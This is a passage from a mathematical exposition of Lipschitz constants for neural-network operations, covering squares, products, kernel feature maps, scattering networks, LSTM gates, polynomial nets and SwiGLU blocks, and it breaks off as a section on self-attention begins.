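The layer-by-layer proofs need every nonlinearity in the network to have a finite Lipschitz constant. ReLU and the modulus have one, but squares, products, exponentials, square roots, logarithms and division by a norm do not. By the Jacobian rule, the Lipschitz constant on a convex set equals the largest slope, and the slopes of these operations have no upper limit.

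### The largest slope of each operation

"Slope" here means the norm of the Jacobian when an operation has several inputs or outputs. $R$ and $a$ are positive numbers, $s$ is the sigmoid's output, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of a standard normal variable.

| Operation | Slope | Largest slope over all inputs | Largest slope on a restricted domain |
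|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 or 1 | 1 | |
| Modulus | 1 | 1 | |
| tanh | $1-\tanh^2 x$ | 1, at $x=0$ | |
| Logistic sigmoid | $s(1-s)$ | 1/4, at $x=0$ | |
| Max pooling, separate blocks | 1 | 1 | |
| GELU, $x\,\Phi(x)$ | $\Phi(x)+x\varphi(x)$ in absolute value | about 1.13, at $x=\sqrt2$ | |
| Square, $x^2$ | $2\lvert x\rvert$ | no limit | $2R$ if $\lvert x\rvert\le R$ |
| Product, $uv$ | $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ | no limit | $\sqrt2\,R$ if $\lvert u\rvert,\lvert v\rvert\le R$ |
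| Exponential, $e^x$ | $e^x$ | no limit | $e^R$ if $x\le R$ |
| Square root, $\sqrt x$ | $1/(2\sqrt x)$ | no limit | $1/(2\sqrt a)$ if $x\ge a$ |
| Logarithm, $\log x$ | $1/x$ | no limit | $1/a$ if $x\ge a$ |
| Division by the norm, $x/\lVert x\rVert$ | $1/\lVert x\rVert$ | no limit | $1/a$ if $\lVert x\rVert\ge a$ |

GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, has a maximum slope of $0.921+0.208=1.129$. This occurs at $x=\sqrt2$, where the derivative of the slope, $(2-x^2)\varphi(x)$, is zero. Luo and colleagues give the same figure, rounded to 1.13, and about 1.1 for the similar function Swish, which is $x$ times its sigmoid. A product bound multiplies the constants of all the layers, so replacing ReLU with GELU in twelve layers multiplies the bound by about 4.3.

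Max pooling copies one value from each block, so for most inputs each row of its Jacobian has a single 1. The product $uv$ has gradient $(v,u)$. If both signals stay between −1 and 1, the product's largest slope is $\sqrt2$. Squaring this gives the factor of 2 that a product of two channels contributes to the squared bound.

Multiplication can lack a global Lipschitz constant only when both factors depend on the input. Scaman and Virmaux give the example of a matrix product $Wx$. It has no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of $W$ and $x$ together, but once training has fixed $W$, its Lipschitz constant as a function of $x$ is the spectral norm of $W$. Their algorithm AutoLip, which applies the composition rule to a network one operation at a time, therefore treats anything that doesn't depend on the input as a constant.

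Dividing a vector by its norm keeps its direction and discards its length. A small change along $x$ doesn't affect the result, while a small change at right angles to $x$ is multiplied by $1/\|x\|$. The restricted domain $\|x\|\ge a$ has a hole in the middle, so it isn't convex and the Jacobian rule doesn't cover it. The Lipschitz constant there is still $1/a$, because $a\,x/\|x\|$ is the nearest point to $x$ in the ball of radius $a$, and projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them.

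### Slopes that grow with the input

The square, the product and the exponential have a finite slope at every input, but the slope grows without limit as the inputs grow, so they have no global Lipschitz constant. They do have a Lipschitz constant on any bounded input domain, because a continuously differentiable map is Lipschitz on every compact convex set.

Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 form a cube, which is compact because it has finitely many dimensions, is bounded, and contains its boundary. If a map is continuously differentiable, the norm of its Jacobian is continuous and therefore has a finite maximum $M$ on this compact set. Because the cube is also convex, the map's Lipschitz constant on it is at most $M$.

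The rule applies to a whole network because a composition of continuously differentiable layers is continuously differentiable. It also covers layers with kinks, such as ReLU, because it only requires the map to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that each point has a neighborhood on which the map is Lipschitz. On a compact set that is not convex, the constant is still finite but can exceed the largest slope, as it did for the function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a gap.

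Even on a bounded interval, the Lipschitz constant can be large. Squaring pixel values from 0 to 255 has a constant of 510, and the exponential on the interval from 0 to 10 has a constant of about 22,000. Dot-product self-attention, the central operation in transformer models, also has a constant that grows with the size of its inputs.

For signals defined on a continuous line, which norm is bounded also matters. A pulse of height $h$ and width $1/h^2$ has energy 1 for every $h$, but squaring has slope $2h$ at the pulse's top. Bounding the L2 norm therefore does not bound the slope, and the set of all signals with energy at most 1 is not compact. Bounding the sup norm by $R$, however, limits the slope to $2R$ at every position.

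### Slopes that are infinite at a point

The square root has no Lipschitz constant even on a bounded interval such as $[0,1]$. Between 0 and $t$, its output changes by $\sqrt t$, so the ratio of output change to input change is $1/\sqrt t$. This ratio is 1,000 for $t=10^{-6}$ and grows without limit as $t$ approaches 0. Restricting the domain to $[0,0.001]$ does not help, because the interval still includes the points near 0 where the slope is unbounded.

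The compactness rule doesn't apply here because the square root has no derivative at 0. The function is continuously differentiable if we remove 0, but the remaining set is not compact, and the slope grows without bound near 0. The logarithm is worse behaved at 0 because its value also goes to minus infinity. Division by the norm is not continuous at 0, because it sends two vectors pointing in opposite directions to points 2 apart, however short the vectors are.

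One repair is to keep the inputs at least a distance $a$ from the bad point, which gives the restricted constants in the table. The other is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$:

- $\sqrt{x+\varepsilon}$ has constant $1/(2\sqrt\varepsilon)$ for $x\ge0$.
- $\log(x+\varepsilon)$ has constant $1/\varepsilon$ for $x\ge0$.
- $x/\sqrt{\|x\|^2+\varepsilon^2}$ has constant $1/\varepsilon$ for all $x$.

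With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, these Lipschitz constants are about 158, 100,000 and 100,000. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes them smaller but makes small inputs harder to distinguish. Layer normalization, which divides a signal by its standard deviation, uses a constant like $\varepsilon$.

A network can contain operations with unbounded slopes and still be Lipschitz. The modulus of a real number is $\sqrt{x^2}$, a square followed by a square root. At a nonzero input $x$, the slopes of these two steps have magnitudes $2|x|$ and $1/(2|x|)$, which multiply to 1. Softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, combines an exponential with a logarithm, and its slope is $e^x/(1+e^x)$, which is always below 1. The composition rule gives no finite bound for either function because it multiplies the worst slopes of the separate steps. In such cases it is better to apply the Jacobian rule to the combined operation.

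### Kernel features

Some feature maps have an infinite slope at every point. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a measure of similarity that equals the inner product of two feature vectors, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$, often with infinitely many entries. The squared distance between the features is therefore

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|^2=k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y).$$

For the Laplace kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|)$, this equals

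$$2-2\exp(-\|x-y\|)\approx 2\|x-y\|\quad\text{for nearby points.}$$

The distance between the features of two inputs $x$ and $y$ is about $\sqrt{2\|x-y\|}$. Inputs 0.0001 apart have features about 0.014 apart, a ratio of 141, and this ratio grows without bound as the inputs approach each other. This happens around every input, so neither restricting inputs to a bounded set nor excluding a single point gives a finite Lipschitz constant.

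The feature map of the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma^2\|x-y\|^2/2)$, has Lipschitz constant at most $\gamma$, because $1-e^{-u}\le u$ implies that the squared feature distance is at most $\gamma^2\|x-y\|^2$. This kernel is rounded at its peak, where $x=y$, whereas the Laplace kernel has a sharp point there. Rounding off that point with a small constant $\varepsilon$ gives the kernel $\exp(-\sqrt{\|x-y\|^2+\varepsilon^2})$, whose feature map has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{e^{-\varepsilon}/\varepsilon}$, or about 10 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

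Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, found exactly which kernels of this type have Lipschitz features. They consider continuous kernels that depend only on the difference between the inputs, $k(x,y)=\kappa(x-y)$. By a classical theorem of Bochner, each such kernel is an average of cosines:

$$k(x,y)=\kappa(0)\;\mathbb E_w\big[\cos(w\cdot(x-y))\big].$$

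This is the kernel of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Its neurons compute $\sqrt{2\kappa(0)}\cos(w\cdot x+b)$, with random weights $w$ and an offset $b$ drawn uniformly from 0 to $2\pi$. In a unit direction $z$, the squared slope of the feature map is the average of the neurons' squared slopes:

$$2\kappa(0)\,\mathbb E\big[(w\cdot z)^2\sin^2(w\cdot x+b)\big]=\kappa(0)\,\mathbb E\big[(w\cdot z)^2\big],$$

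since $\sin^2$ averages to 1/2 over the offset. The result is the same at every input $x$. Taking the steepest direction gives the Lipschitz constant, $\sqrt{\kappa(0)\,\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\mathbb E[ww^\top]$. The constant is finite exactly when the weights have a finite second moment, $\mathbb E\|w\|^2<\infty$. Earlier work had shown that this condition is sufficient. Reverdi and colleagues proved that it is also necessary and that the formula gives the exact constant.

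For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, the weights follow the Cauchy distribution, with density $1/(\pi(1+w^2))$. The density times $w^2$ approaches $1/\pi$ for large $|w|$, so the second moment is infinite. Every neuron has a finite Lipschitz constant, but steep neurons are common enough to make the average infinite. Sampling $N$ neurons gives a finite constant, which typically grows like $\sqrt N$.

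The Matérn kernels, a family with an adjustable smoothness $\nu$, have a finite Lipschitz constant only when $\nu>1$. With unit length scale, the constant is $\sqrt{\nu/(\nu-1)}$, which is 1.73 at $\nu=1.5$ and about 10 at $\nu=1.01$. The Laplace kernel is the case $\nu=1/2$, so it has no finite constant.

Reverdi and colleagues also treat the Wiener kernel, $\min(x,y)$ for inputs between 0 and 1, which does not depend only on $x-y$. Its feature map has no Lipschitz constant even on this bounded interval. The squared feature distance is $x+y-2\min(x,y)=|x-y|$, so the ratio of feature distance to input distance is $1/\sqrt{|x-y|}$, which grows without bound as $x$ approaches $y$.

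The same problem arises for standard neural networks when their training is described by the neural tangent kernel, which models how very wide networks learn by gradient descent. The kernel's features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) proves that this feature map is not Lipschitz for ReLU networks. The derivatives contain ReLU's slope, which jumps from 0 to 1 when a neuron switches on. The share of neurons that switch between two nearby inputs is proportional to the angle between them, so the squared feature distance grows in proportion to the input distance, as it does for the Laplace kernel. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) shows that the two kernels also share a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions a kernel can represent. *An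 Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) specifies that this result requires the inputs to lie on a sphere.

A trained ReLU network still has a finite Lipschitz constant. What fails is a bound that would cover every function built from the kernel's features. If $h$ is such a function and $\|h\|$ its norm in the function space, a feature map with constant $L$ guarantees that $h$ has constant at most $L\|h\|$. The Laplace kernel gives only

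$$|h(x)-h(y)|\le\|h\|\sqrt{2\|x-y\|}.$$

An inequality of this form, with the input distance raised to a power below 1, is a Hölder bound. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) collects conditions under which kernels give either type of bound. A Hölder bound still limits the effect of small perturbations, but less tightly. If $\|h\|=1$, changing the output by 0.1 requires moving the input by at least 0.005, whereas a Lipschitz constant of 1 would require at least 0.1.

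### The modulus and its square in scattering networks

Mallat required the nonlinear step between the wavelet transform and the averaging to be nonexpansive and to give the same result whether it comes before or after a deformation of the signal. Together, these requirements force it to act on each value separately. He also required it to preserve the size of each value. Among the operations that remain, he chose the modulus because it removes all variation in phase and so gives the most regular output.

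Like the modulus, the squared modulus acts on each value separately and removes the phase. The two carry the same information, since each can be computed from the other, but squaring changes distances and energies. *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (2013) shows that with the modulus and energy-preserving wavelets, the energy of the input equals the energy of the features collected so far plus the energy still inside the network. This equality fails when the modulus is squared. Doubling the amplitude of a recording doubles every feature of a modulus network, but in a network of squares it multiplies the features after one, two and three rounds of wavelets by 4, 16 and 256.

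The modulus also has a drawback, which is its kink at zero. The squared modulus is smooth. If a wavelet's output occupies a band 50 hertz wide, its squared modulus contains no frequencies above 50 hertz, while the kinks in its modulus can create much higher ones.

*Linear Time Complexity Deep Fourier Scattering Network and Extension to Nonlinear Invariants* (2017) chooses the square for its smoothness and for an expected gain in signal-to-noise ratio. The argument rests on the inequality

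$$\big||a|^2-|b|^2\big|\le(|a|+|b|)\,|a-b|.$$

Squaring shrinks differences between small values, which are often noise, and enlarges differences between large ones. To keep $|a|+|b|$ below 1, the paper rescales each input so that its absolute values sum to 1. This limits $|a|$ and $|b|$ each to the filter's largest absolute value, so when two different signals are compared, $|a|+|b|$ is certain to stay below 1 only if that value is below 1/2.

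The rescaling also divides the input by a norm. If the absolute values of a faint recording sum to 0.001, rescaling can enlarge a small disturbance a thousandfold before the signal reaches the first filter. Balan and colleagues avoid the division by assuming a fixed limit on the input's sup norm. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 satisfy this assumption without rescaling.

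## Squares and products on bounded signals

Squaring a number $M$ times in a row gives $x^{2^M}$, which has slope $2^M x^{2^M-1}$. For inputs between $-R$ and $R$, the Lipschitz constant is therefore

$$2^M R^{\,2^M-1}.$$

With three rounds of squaring, the constant is 1/16 for $R=1/2$, 8 for $R=1$ and 1,024 for $R=2$. With five rounds, it is 32 for $R=1$ and about 69 billion for $R=2$.

For $R=2$, repeated squaring can take a signal from 2 to 4, 16 and 256, so each squaring acts at a steeper point than the one before. For $R=1$, the signals stay in range, but each squaring can still double the difference between two signals. A proof for a network that squares its signals in every layer must bound both the size of the signals and the slope of the square.

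### The squared modulus

Balan and colleagues do this for a scattering network in which the squared modulus $|\cdot|^2$ replaces the modulus (their Theorem 2.6). Suppose that both inputs have sup norm at most $R$, and that every filter $g$ that feeds a square satisfies

$$\|g\|_1\le\min\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt R},\;\frac{1}{2R}\Big),$$

where the L1 norm $\|g\|_1$ is the filter's total absolute weight. Then the theorem for nonexpansive nonlinearities holds without any change, and the squared Lipschitz bound is again $B_1\prod_{m=2}^{N}\max(1,B_m)$.

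The limit $1/\sqrt R$ keeps the signals in range. If a signal $u$ has sup norm at most $R$, Young's inequality gives

$$\|u*g\|_\infty\le\|u\|_\infty\|g\|_1\le R\cdot\frac1{\sqrt R}=\sqrt R,$$

so the squared modulus of $u*g$ is at most $R$ again. By induction, no signal anywhere in the network exceeds $R$.

The limit $1/(2R)$ cancels the slope of the square. Let $u$ and $v$ be the signals that reach a node from the two inputs. At every position,

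$$\big||u*g|^2-|v*g|^2\big|=\big(|u*g|+|v*g|\big)\,\big||u*g|-|v*g|\big|\le(R+R)\,\frac{1}{2R}\,\big|(u-v)*g\big|.$$

The factors in front of the last term multiply to 1, so squaring never increases the difference between two values that occur in this network. The inequality $y_m+z_m\le B_my_{m-1}$ from the layer-by-layer proof therefore still holds, and the rest of that proof carries over.

For $R$ above 1/4, the stricter limit is $1/(2R)$. A filter's L1 norm can then be at most 1/2 for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and at most 1/510 for values from 0 to 255. A filter's gain never exceeds its L1 norm, so at $R=1$ every filter must reduce the amplitude of every wave by at least half. The Haar wavelet has L1 norm 1 and would have to be divided by 2. A signal with a largest value of 1 is then at most 1/4 after one layer, 1/64 after two and 1/16,384 after three, so the deeper features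 become tiny next to the smoothed copy of the input.

The proof works for somewhat larger filters than the theorem allows. Squaring is nonexpansive wherever the filtered signals have absolute value at most 1/2, and their squares are then at most 1/4. If the first layer's filters have L1 norm at most $1/(2R)$, every later filter can have L1 norm up to 2 and these bounds still hold. For pixel values up to 255, only the first layer then needs filters with L1 norm as small as 1/510. Dividing the pixel values by 255 and using filters with L1 norm 1/2 would give the same signals after that layer, so much of the apparent restriction comes from the choice of units.

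It is also possible to keep larger filters and accept a larger constant. With $R=1$ and filters of L1 norm 1, the signals stay between 0 and 1, and the square has slope at most 2. Its effect on squared distances is a factor of 4, which the Bessel bound can absorb:

$$B=\sup_\omega\Big(|\hat\phi(\omega)|^2+4\sum_\lambda|\hat\psi_\lambda(\omega)|^2\Big).$$

The squared gains of the Haar network add up to at most 1, so this factor is at most 4 in each of the three layers with wavelets. The squared Lipschitz bound is therefore $4^3=64$, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 8. The same bound holds for squaring a number three times on the interval from −1 to 1.

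### Energy limits and sup-norm limits

The earlier example of a tall, thin pulse showed that limiting a signal's energy does not limit the slope of squaring. Filtering the signal first removes this problem. The pulse has height $h$ and an area of only $1/h$, so a smooth filter turns it into roughly a copy of the filter scaled by $1/h$, which shrinks as the pulse gets taller.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the general rule:

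$$|(f*g)(x)|\le\|f\|_2\,\|g\|_2.$$

If $\|f\|_2\le E$ and the filter $g$ has a finite L2 norm, the filtered signal has modulus at most $E\|g\|_2$ everywhere, so squaring it has slope at most $2E\|g\|_2$. This gives an energy version of the theorem for the squared modulus. Suppose every filter has L2 norm at most $1/(2E)$ and gain at most 2. The filtered signals then have modulus at most 1/2, so squaring is nonexpansive. The filter at most doubles a signal's L2 norm, and squaring then at least halves it, because squaring multiplies each value by at most 1/2 in modulus. The next layer therefore receives signals with L2 norm at most $E$, and the argument repeats.

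For images, the sup norm usually gives a better estimate. A 224 × 224 grayscale image with values between 0 and 1 can have an L2 norm of up to 224. A filter that averages over 3 × 3 pixels has L1 norm 1 and L2 norm 1/3. The sup-norm estimate of the filtered image's maximum is 1, which is exact for an all-white image, whereas the energy estimate can reach about 75. The energy estimate is better for a single bright pixel on a black background, where it is 1/3 and the sup-norm estimate is 1, while the true maximum is 1/9.

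### Products and gates

Many networks multiply two channels, where one carries information and the other controls how much of it passes. Balan and colleagues give the example of the long short-term memory (LSTM), a network for sequences that uses these products as gates to control what it stores, keeps and outputs.

Their Theorem 3.3 covers networks with pointwise products of two channels. It assumes that both inputs have sup norm at most 1 and that all filters before the nonlinearities have L1 norm at most 1. The product formula for the squared Lipschitz bound then holds if the squared gain of every filter that feeds a product counts twice in the layer's Bessel bound.

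A filter with L1 norm at most 1 keeps a signal between −1 and 1, by Young's inequality. So does a nonlinearity that never increases absolute values, such as the modulus, ReLU or tanh. The product of two numbers between −1 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1.

To bound the difference, let $a$ and $b$ be the two factors for one input, and $a'$ and $b'$ the factors for the other. Adding and subtracting the mixed term $ab'$ gives

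$$ab-a'b'=a(b-b')+(a-a')b'.$$

Since $|a|$ and $|b'|$ are at most 1, the product changes by at most $|a-a'|+|b-b'|$. The inequality $(s+t)^2\le2s^2+2t^2$ then gives

$$|ab-a'b'|^2\le2|a-a'|^2+2|b-b'|^2.$$

The factor of 2 is the best possible. If $a$ and $b$ both fall from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, the squared change in their product is almost $4\varepsilon^2$, while the squared changes in $a$ and $b$ add up to $2\varepsilon^2$.

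Some gates need no limit on their inputs. An LSTM multiplies a logistic sigmoid by a tanh, which gives $s(u)\tanh(v)$. Let $s$ be the sigmoid's output and $t$ the output of the tanh. The squared slope of the product is

$$s^2\big[(1-s)^2t^2+(1-t^2)^2\big].$$

For a fixed $s$, this is a convex function of $t^2$, so its maximum lies at $t^2=0$ or $t^2=1$, where it equals $s^2$ or $s^2(1-s)^2$. Both are at most 1, so this gate is nonexpansive for all inputs. The LSTM's forget gate is harder to bound because it multiplies a stored value that no saturating function limits. If the stored value is $c$, the slope with respect to the gate's input can reach $|c|/4$. The stored value starts at zero and grows by at most 1 per step, so after $n$ steps this slope is at most $n/4$. The slope is therefore bounded for any given sequence length, but no single bound covers all lengths.

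### Checking the three-layer example

Balan and colleagues used a three-layer network with p-norm merges and one product as a test. The calculation behind the network's two constants, 98.3 from path counting and $\sqrt2$ from the layer-by-layer proof, contains a numerical error and a more serious problem with the theorem's conditions.

The error is in the squared bound from path counting, printed as 966.26. Its square root is 31.1, which doesn't match the reported constant of 98.3. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since the square root of 9,662.6 is 98.3. Putting the listed filter norms into the paper's formula gives 9,799, whose square root is 99.0, so the reported constant is right to within about 1%.

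The more serious problem is that the theorem requires L1 norms of at most 1, but the filters ahead of the product have norms between 2.05 and 2.32. The paper still states that the theorem's conditions hold. These filters have gain 1 across whole frequency bands, and any such filter has an L1 norm above 1. Dividing the filters by their norms would bring the norms down to 1 but roughly halve the gains.

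The effect on the constant depends on the size of the inputs. Take $p=2$, the least favorable case that the paper allows. For inputs with sup norm 1, Young's inequality lets the two multiplied signals reach 10.1 and 8.3. The product's slope is then at most $\sqrt{10.1^2+8.3^2}$, or about 13.1. All the other layers have a Bessel bound of 1, so the layer-by-layer proof gives a constant of 13.1 for these inputs. To ensure that neither multiplied signal exceeds 1, the inputs must have sup norm at most 0.099, and only for such inputs do the listed norms prove the constant $\sqrt2$. Path counting bounds the product in the same way, so its result needs the same correction:

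| Sup norm of the inputs | Path counting | Layer-by-layer proof |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0.099 | 99.0 | 1.41 |
| at most 1 | 876 | 13.1 |

The layer-by-layer constant is about 70 times smaller in both rows, so the paper's main conclusion still holds. The largest ratio in the random trials, 1.19, is consistent with every figure in the table. However, the paper doesn't give the amplitude of the random signals, so it is unclear which row this ratio should be compared with.

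Smaller filters alone would not fix the example, because a 2-norm merge of three signals that each reach 1 can produce $\sqrt3$. Signals in a network that mixes p-norm merges with products can therefore leave the range from −1 to 1 even when every filter has L1 norm 1. Such a network needs its own estimate of how large the signals can get.

Zou and colleagues avoid the difficulty by limiting the activations instead of the inputs. They require every nonlinearity $\sigma_k$ that feeds a product to have absolute value at most 1. Tanh and the logistic sigmoid meet this condition, but ReLU and the modulus must be capped. The constant is then global and doesn't depend on the size of the inputs or the L1 norms of the filters. In the three-layer example, capping the two multiplied signals at 1 would make $\sqrt2$ valid for every input. The 2020 journal version keeps this condition.

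Their proof also covers products of $K$ channels. Let $a_k$ and $a_k'$ be the activations of channel $k$ for the two inputs. Changing one factor at a time gives

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}a_k-\prod_{k=1}^{K}a_k'=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{k<j}a_k\Big)(a_j-a_j')\Big(\prod_{k>j}a_k'\Big).$$

Each factor in the outer parentheses has absolute value at most 1, so the product changes by at most the sum of the channels' changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared change in the product is at most $K$ times the sum of the channels' squared changes.

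### Polynomial networks

Some networks consist entirely of products. One reason to build them is encryption: common schemes for computing on encrypted data support only addition and multiplication, which rules out ReLU. Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets*, studied networks of the form

$$f(z)=C\,\big(U_1z\circ U_2z\circ\cdots\circ U_kz\big),$$

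where $\circ$ multiplies vectors entry by entry and $C,U_1,\dots,U_k$ are learned matrices. Each output is a polynomial of degree $k$ in the input.

They measured distances in the sup norm. Let $\|U\|_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute values along a row of $U$. For inputs with $\|z\|_\infty\le1$, the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$k\,\|C\|_\infty\prod_{i=1}^{k}\|U_i\|_\infty.$$

This follows from changing one factor at a time, as above. Each entry of $U_iz$ is at most $\|U_i\|_\infty$, and it changes by at most $\|U_i\|_\infty$ times the change in $z$. The product of $k$ such entries therefore changes by at most $k\prod_i\|U_i\|_\infty$ times the change in $z$, and multiplying by $C$ gives the remaining factor. If the inputs can be as large as $R$, the bound is multiplied by $R^{k-1}$. With a single entry and all weights equal to 1, the network computes $z^k$, and for $k=2^M$ the bound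 equals the constant for repeated squaring.

The weights affect the bound much more than the factor $k$ does. Suppose $C$ has norm 1. If every $U_i$ also has norm 1, the bound is 4 for degree 4 and 10 for degree 10. If every $U_i$ has norm 2, the bound is 64 for degree 4 and 10,240 for degree 10.

Zhu and colleagues therefore limited these norms during training. After every few training steps, they projected each row of each matrix onto the set of rows whose absolute values sum to at most a chosen limit. They proved that a convolutional layer's norm equals the largest total absolute weight of any output channel, so the projection can work directly on the filter weights. On image datasets including Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a range of limits improved both accuracy and resistance to adversarial attacks compared with unconstrained training. Outside that range, stronger limits increased resistance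 but reduced accuracy. These experiments measured robustness by running attacks, so they support the method as a training technique but do not show how large the certified radii would be.

*Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to activations that are ratios of polynomials. It bounds their slope for inputs between $-B$ and $B$, with $B$ around 3, and suggests layer normalization to keep inputs in that range. But layer normalization fixes the energy of the whole vector, so one of its $d$ entries can still be as large as $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is 27.7 for $d=768$. A guarantee for every input would need this larger $B$, or clipping inputs to between $-3$ and $3$.

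### Squares and gates in language models

Squares and products are also common in large language models. In many of them, each layer contains a SwiGLU block, which computes

$$W_o\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_gz)\circ W_vz\big],\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

SiLU is another name for Swish, and $W_o$, $W_g$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices. For large positive $t$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(t)$ is close to $t$, so the block multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input. *PowLU* (2026) points out that the block's output approaches a square and links this to extreme activation values during training, which are especially troublesome in low-precision arithmetic. It proposes an activation that grows more slowly, and reports fewer sudden jumps in the training loss for models of up to 124 billion parameters. Other models use squared ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)^2$. *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts it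 from the Nemotron-3 architecture and finds that its training loss differs from SwiGLU's by at most about 1%.

Neither block has a global Lipschitz constant. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the compactness argument to conclude that SwiGLU has a finite constant on any bounded set, but that argument does not give the constant's value. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, derives explicit bounds for both blocks.

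For squared ReLU without offsets, the block is $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z)^2$, and its Jacobian is

$$2\,W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z)\big)\,W_1.$$

The norm of the diagonal matrix is its largest entry, which is at most the largest absolute value in $W_1z$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that value is at most $r\|z\|$, where $r$ is the largest L2 norm of any row of $W_1$. The slope is therefore at most $2\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\,r\,\|z\|$. This is the discrete counterpart of passing a signal with limited energy through a filter of finite L2 norm and then squaring the result. Each row of $W_1$ corresponds to a filter.

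The remaining step is to limit $\|z\|$. Pethick passes the input $x$ through a normalization layer first,

$$z=\frac{\tau x}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\rho^2}},$$

where $\rho=\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is the root mean square of the $d$ entries of $x$ and $\tau$ is a constant. The length of $z$ stays below $\tau\sqrt d$, and the layer itself has slope at most 1, so the composition rule gives a bound of $2\tau\sqrt d\,\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\,r$. However, $z$ is only close to its maximum length when $x$ is very long, and there the normalization layer has a small slope, $\tau/\sqrt{\tau^2+\rho^2}$. The length of $z$ times this slope is

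$$\sqrt d\,\frac{\tau^2\rho}{\tau^2+\rho^2},$$

which has a maximum of $\tau\sqrt d/2$ at $\rho=\tau$. Treating the two steps together therefore halves the bound.

For SwiGLU, the same method gives a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\frac{\tau\sqrt d}{2}\,\|W_o\|\,\big(1.1\,r_v\|W_g\|+r_g\|W_v\|\big),$$

where $r_g$ and $r_v$ are the largest row norms of $W_g$ and $W_v$, and 1.1 is the largest slope of SiLU. The two terms come from the product rule. In each of them, one factor changes while the other stays at its largest possible value.

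The row norms matter because a matrix can have a large spectral norm even when each of its rows is short. For $d=64$, $\tau=1$ and $\|W_o\|=1$, if $W_g$ and $W_v$ both have spectral norm $s$ and largest row norm $r$, the bound is about $8.4\,rs$. If training limits only the spectral norm, $r$ can be as large as $s$, so the bound guarantees that the block is nonexpansive only for $s\le0.345$. If training also keeps $r$ at or below $s/2$, the guarantee holds up to $s=0.488$.

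Pethick tested this on a synthetic ten-class task labeled by another SwiGLU block with 64 inputs and 256 hidden units. At 70% accuracy, limiting both norms gave a median certified radius 1.2 times as large as limiting the spectral norm alone. When the labeling block used only 8 of its 256 hidden units, the additional limit did not help.

### Keeping signals in range

A constant that holds only for bounded inputs becomes a global one if the network first forces every input into the required range. The constant of the whole system is then at most the constant of this first step times the constant on the bounded set. Three common choices for the range from $-R$ to $R$ differ considerably:

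| First step | Lipschitz constant | Result for 3 and 200 when $R=255$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 3 and 200 |
| $R\tanh(x/R)$ | 1 | 3.0 and 167.1 |
| $R\tanh(x)$ | $R$ | 253.7 and 255.0 |

Clipping replaces values above $R$ with $R$ and values below $-R$ with $-R$. It leaves inputs in range unchanged, and it is nonexpansive because it projects each input onto a convex set, the cube of signals with sup norm at most $R$. Clipping to the interval from 0 to 1 does not change images whose pixel values lie in that interval, and it brings perturbed images that fall outside it back into range.

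Balan and colleagues suggest $R\tanh(x)$, whose slope at zero is $R$. With $R=1$ this is harmless, but with $R=255$ it multiplies the constant by 255 and pushes nearly every pixel value to the top of the range. Using $R\tanh(x/R)$ instead reduces the slope at zero to 1. This version is smooth, unlike clipping, but it compresses values that were already in range.

Projection also works for energy limits. Shortening every vector longer than $E$ to length $E$, without changing its direction, is a projection onto a ball and therefore nonexpansive. Pethick gives a smooth alternative that leaves vectors unchanged up to a chosen length, then uses a tanh to make the output length level off.

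A network can also clip its internal signals. If it clips each filtered signal at 1/2 before squaring, the squaring is nonexpansive whatever the L1 norms of the filters, but the network can no longer distinguish between responses stronger than 1/2.

This loss of information can seriously harm language models. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that training diverged early when the model clipped its activations at 100 or lower. It also cites earlier findings that clipping the largest activations of a trained model often makes its output nearly random.

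Limiting large activations may harm a model less if the limit is in place from the start of training. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a gate that stays bounded for large positive inputs. Models trained with the bounded gate from the start reached nearly the same loss as SwiGLU models, whereas capping the gate of a trained SwiGLU model increased its loss in every run. The models had only 9 million and 30 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds at larger scales. A bounded gate alone does not guarantee a global Lipschitz constant, because the other factor in the product, $W_vz$, can still grow without limit. That factor needs its own cap or a normalization layer before the block.

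## Self-attention and normalization on bounded inputs

Self-attention lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. Like a SwiGLU block, it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so it has no global Lipschitz constant. Most transformers normalize the input of each attention layer, which confines that input to a bounded set, where attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. But the normalization itself has a large Lipschitz constant, and the bounds for the two steps together are large.

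### Dot-product self-attention

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, called tokens. In text, a token stands for a word or part of a word. In an image, it stands for a small square patch. Self-attention first computes a score for each pair of tokens,

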